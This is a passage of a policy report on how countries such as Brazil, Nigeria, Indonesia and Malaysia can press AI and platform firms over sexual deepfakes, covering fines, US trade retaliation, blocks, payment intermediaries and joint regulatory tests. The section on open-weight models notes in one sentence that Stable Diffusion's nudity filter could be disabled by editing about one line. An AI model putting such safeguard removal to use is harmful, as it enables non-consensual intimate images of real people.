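| $220 million, Meta in Nigeria | $220 million | 220 ÷ 18.7 | 11.8 hours |

If Meta had ignored the Brazilian order for a whole year, the daily fines would have totaled $3.2 million, or about ten minutes of its revenue. ByteDance's fine of 153.7 million reais equals about 1.7 hours of its revenue. The ANPD offered to reduce it by 25%, to 115.3 million reais, if ByteDance paid on time and gave up its appeal, according to Diário da Região's *Brasil multa TikTok em R$ 153,7 mi por falhas em dados* (2026). The reduced fine equals about 76 minutes of revenue.

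A company deciding whether to obey also weighs how likely a fine is and how soon it would come. Suppose Meta had thought in January 2021 that it had a one in four chance of a $220 million fine 42 months later, and discounted future money at 10% a year. The expected cost would have been 220 × 0.25 × 0.72, or about $39 million, which Meta earns in roughly two hours.

These fines look weaker than they are when compared with worldwide revenue, though. Meta's gains from breaking a Nigerian rule come mostly from Nigeria. If it earned $5 a year from each of 50 million Nigerian users, which is only a guess, the fine would take more than ten months of its income there. That would explain why the company talked about leaving. The ByteDance decision also requires the company, regardless of any discount on the fine, to delete the data of users aged 13 to 18 if nobody names a legal guardian for them within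 60 working days.

Losing a market costs more than most fines. Fahmi estimated that Meta earned about $1.5 million a day in Malaysia in 2023, so a full block there would have cost it about 170 times as much per day as the fine Brazil threatened. A chatbot developer with few paying subscribers in a country would lose much less.

### Pressure from Washington

A government that presses an American company may face trade retaliation from the United States. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) retaliate when it finds that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and harms American commerce. USTR opened an inquiry into Brazil in July 2025, and its notice cited the Brazilian Supreme Court's ruling on platform liability. A technology lobby group had asked Washington in October 2024 to act against Brazil's suspension of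 X and its data protection law, according to Global Voices' *A report shows that Trump’s move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech’s* (2025).

On 1 June 2026, USTR (2026) found several Brazilian practices unreasonable, including trade preferences, deforestation and weak anti-corruption enforcement. The digital findings concerned secret court orders to take down political content and suspend US residents' profiles, sometimes worldwide. They also covered fines, restrictions on companies' assets and the closure of a site. Those tools had worked against X in 2024. In July, USTR imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained of Brazil "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech".

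USTR has a point about secrecy, because someone whose account disappears worldwide under an order they can't see has little chance to contest it. Its objection to fines for disobedience is much weaker, since courts everywhere use them. Brazil replied that its rules apply equally to domestic and foreign firms, and that the orders against X protected a police investigation while users were exposing and threatening officers. The Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) also noted that USTR had declined, for the time being, to make findings on the platform-liability ruling or on data transfers. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, criticised the use of tariffs against social media rules in *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil’s Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media*.

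Grok does not appear in USTR's findings, but a Brazilian official who wants to suspend it must now consider the effect on exporters. On 25 November Greer proposed further tariffs on goods such as sugar and aircraft (LatinNews, 2026). The ANPD aimed to reach a preliminary decision on Grok by the end of June, between USTR's findings and the tariff. It has been silent since, but its backlog and the October election could explain that as well as trade pressure could. Brazil also kept regulating. Lula signed the two platform decrees twelve days before USTR's findings, and in August the ANPD sent questions to the makers of American chatbots. Its one large fine, however, was against a Chinese-owned company.

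Malaysia and Indonesia made their concessions in trade agreements. Malaysia agreed in October 2025 to exempt American social media and cloud companies from paying 6% of their revenue into a fund for rural networks, according to SoyaCincau (2025). If the levy had applied to all of Meta's estimated Malaysian revenue, the exemption would save Meta about $33 million a year, more than the one-time record fine Brazil imposed on ByteDance.

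Malaysia also agreed to repeal or permanently suspend a directive on redirecting internet lookups to local servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*. Redirection would have stopped users from getting round a block with a foreign lookup service. It would also have made censorship easier, so many Malaysians will not object to the directive's repeal or suspension.

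The agreement did not stop Malaysia from blocking Grok less than three months later. Digital minister Gobind Singh Deo had told Parliament that it was non-binding and did not affect the country's sovereignty, according to Newswav's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty*. But Malaysia still has something to lose, because in November 2026 it was negotiating to keep total US tariffs on its goods at or below 19%. It expected the talks to continue into 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026).

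Indonesia signed the *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) on 19 February, eighteen days after it began to restore Grok. The agreement bars it from discriminating against American digital services. A block on Grok alone would probably be allowed, because Indonesia left ChatGPT and Gemini, which are also American, online. The agreement also bars Indonesia from demanding source code as a condition of doing business, but lets a regulator obtain it for a specific investigation. It is unclear whether "source code" includes a model's trained weights, and an investigator would learn much more about Grok from testing the weights than from reading the code.

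The enforcement terms favour the United States over Indonesia. Either country may impose extra tariffs or act under its own law if it thinks the other has broken the agreement, and either can end it with 30 days' notice, but Indonesia has far more reason to fear American tariffs than the United States has to fear Indonesian ones. Cambodia and Thailand gave similar assurances on digital services, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Pushes for a US-Led Digital Economy That’s Free of Tariffs* (2025).

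### Exits and misused blocks

Companies can also threaten to leave, as Meta did in Nigeria, but even if they do leave, they may come back. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data, and restored it about four weeks later with an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used for training. Italy has the backing of the European Union, however, and a company might take much longer to return to a country without it, such as Kenya.

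Nigeria's suspension of Twitter shows the danger of using blocking as leverage. The government suspended the service in June 2021, days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. The suspension lasted seven months, and the government said that Twitter had agreed to open a local office and pay tax. The suspension worked as leverage, but it also cut millions of people off from the platform over a president's grievance. In 2022 the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ruled it unlawful.

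The governments that can block services fastest have the fewest checks on what they block. Indonesia's ministry did not need a judge's approval, and Kenya's 2025 amendments do not clearly require it. In Brazil, only a court can suspend a whole service, which probably delays relief for victims. That delay seems worth accepting, provided that a regulator can still stop a single feature at once, as the ANPD can with a preventive measure. Indonesia or Kenya would gain much of the same protection if emergency blocks expired after a short period unless a court renewed them.

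### When there is no company to order

The leverage described so far applies to a company that runs the model itself and wants access to the country. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as a file that anyone can download. Whoever has the file can run the model on their own computer, so there is no account to suspend and no website to block. Users can also remove safeguards easily. The original Stable Diffusion image generator, released in 2022, had a nudity filter in a separate piece of code, which users could switch off by editing about one line.

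A developer cannot recall a model file once others have copied it. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its copy from the main download site in August 2024, but other people had already posted theirs. An order from Brazil or Nigeria would at best affect the developer's next version.

Most people who want to undress a classmate don't run models themselves. They use a small app or website built on one, and that business depends on other companies:

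- App stores bring it customers, which is why the ANPD wrote to Apple and Google.
- Hosting companies run its servers. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew its support.
- Payment firms collect its money. In the same month Civitai, an American site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies.

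Payment firms may be the most promising of these sources of leverage for the eight countries. Visa and Mastercard operate in all of them and depend on local banks, which the central bank supervises. A central bank could ask card networks to stop serving a list of undressing apps without having to find out who owns them. But payment firms tend to cut off far more than anyone asked for. In July 2025 their demands led the game stores Steam and Itch.io to remove or hide many lawful adult games, and the developers had no regulator to complain to. Publishing the list and allowing appeals would reduce that risk.

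This pressure doesn't affect apps that are free or take cryptocurrency. If a student runs the model on a laptop at home, there is no intermediary to pressure. Mexico's approach of punishing whoever made or shared the picture is then the only one in the table that still works, and only if prosecutors can prove who that was.

### Acting together

On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection and privacy authorities issued the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*. They told organisations to build safeguards against non-consensual intimate images, be open about what their systems can do, remove harmful content quickly and protect children in particular. Authorities from Brazil, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines signed. None from India, Indonesia, Malaysia or the United States did, although Indonesia and Malaysia were two of the three countries whose governments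 had blocked Grok.

The statement names no company, sets no deadline and announces no joint investigation. Its signatories only "aim to share information" on their approaches, where their laws allow it. It came more than a month after X's claimed worldwide block, so it cannot have contributed to that decision. Its more modest value is that it makes contact between regulators easier. A Kenyan official, for example, can now ask the ANPD how it tested Grok without first having to establish contact. Mexico has kept its place in this network because the unit in the anti-corruption ministry that took over the work of the abolished INAI signed the statement.

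Regulators in different countries can investigate a company together, as the British and Canadian privacy regulators did after a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe. In June 2025 Britain fined the company £2.31 million, but the Canadian commissioner had no power to fine it. An authority with few staff could contribute evidence from its own country to such a case and leave the penalty to a partner whose fines the company has to pay.

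Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, which together have more than 430 million people, missed a chance to do something similar in January 2026. Their blocks on Grok overlapped for five days. If they had set one shared condition for lifting the blocks, X would have had to meet it or lose all three markets. Instead, each government negotiated separately, which left Indonesia to hold out alone for more than a week.

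Trajano wants the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, to agree on common expectations, including risk assessments, safety built into image tools and talks with regulators before a product's release. ASEAN works by consensus, and its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary, so binding rules are unlikely soon. Under its trade agreement with the United States, Indonesia must communicate with Washington before entering a digital trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests, but a set of principles on sexual deepfakes would probably not count as such an agreement.

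The eight countries could run a shared test without a treaty. Officials in each country could upload photographs of consenting colleagues to the same chatbots in the same week, make the same 50 requests and publish the results. For a result of two thirds, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points with 50 attempts in one country and about five with 400 attempts across all eight. Comparing the results would also show whether a company had kept a promise in the Philippines but ignored the same problem in Nigeria.
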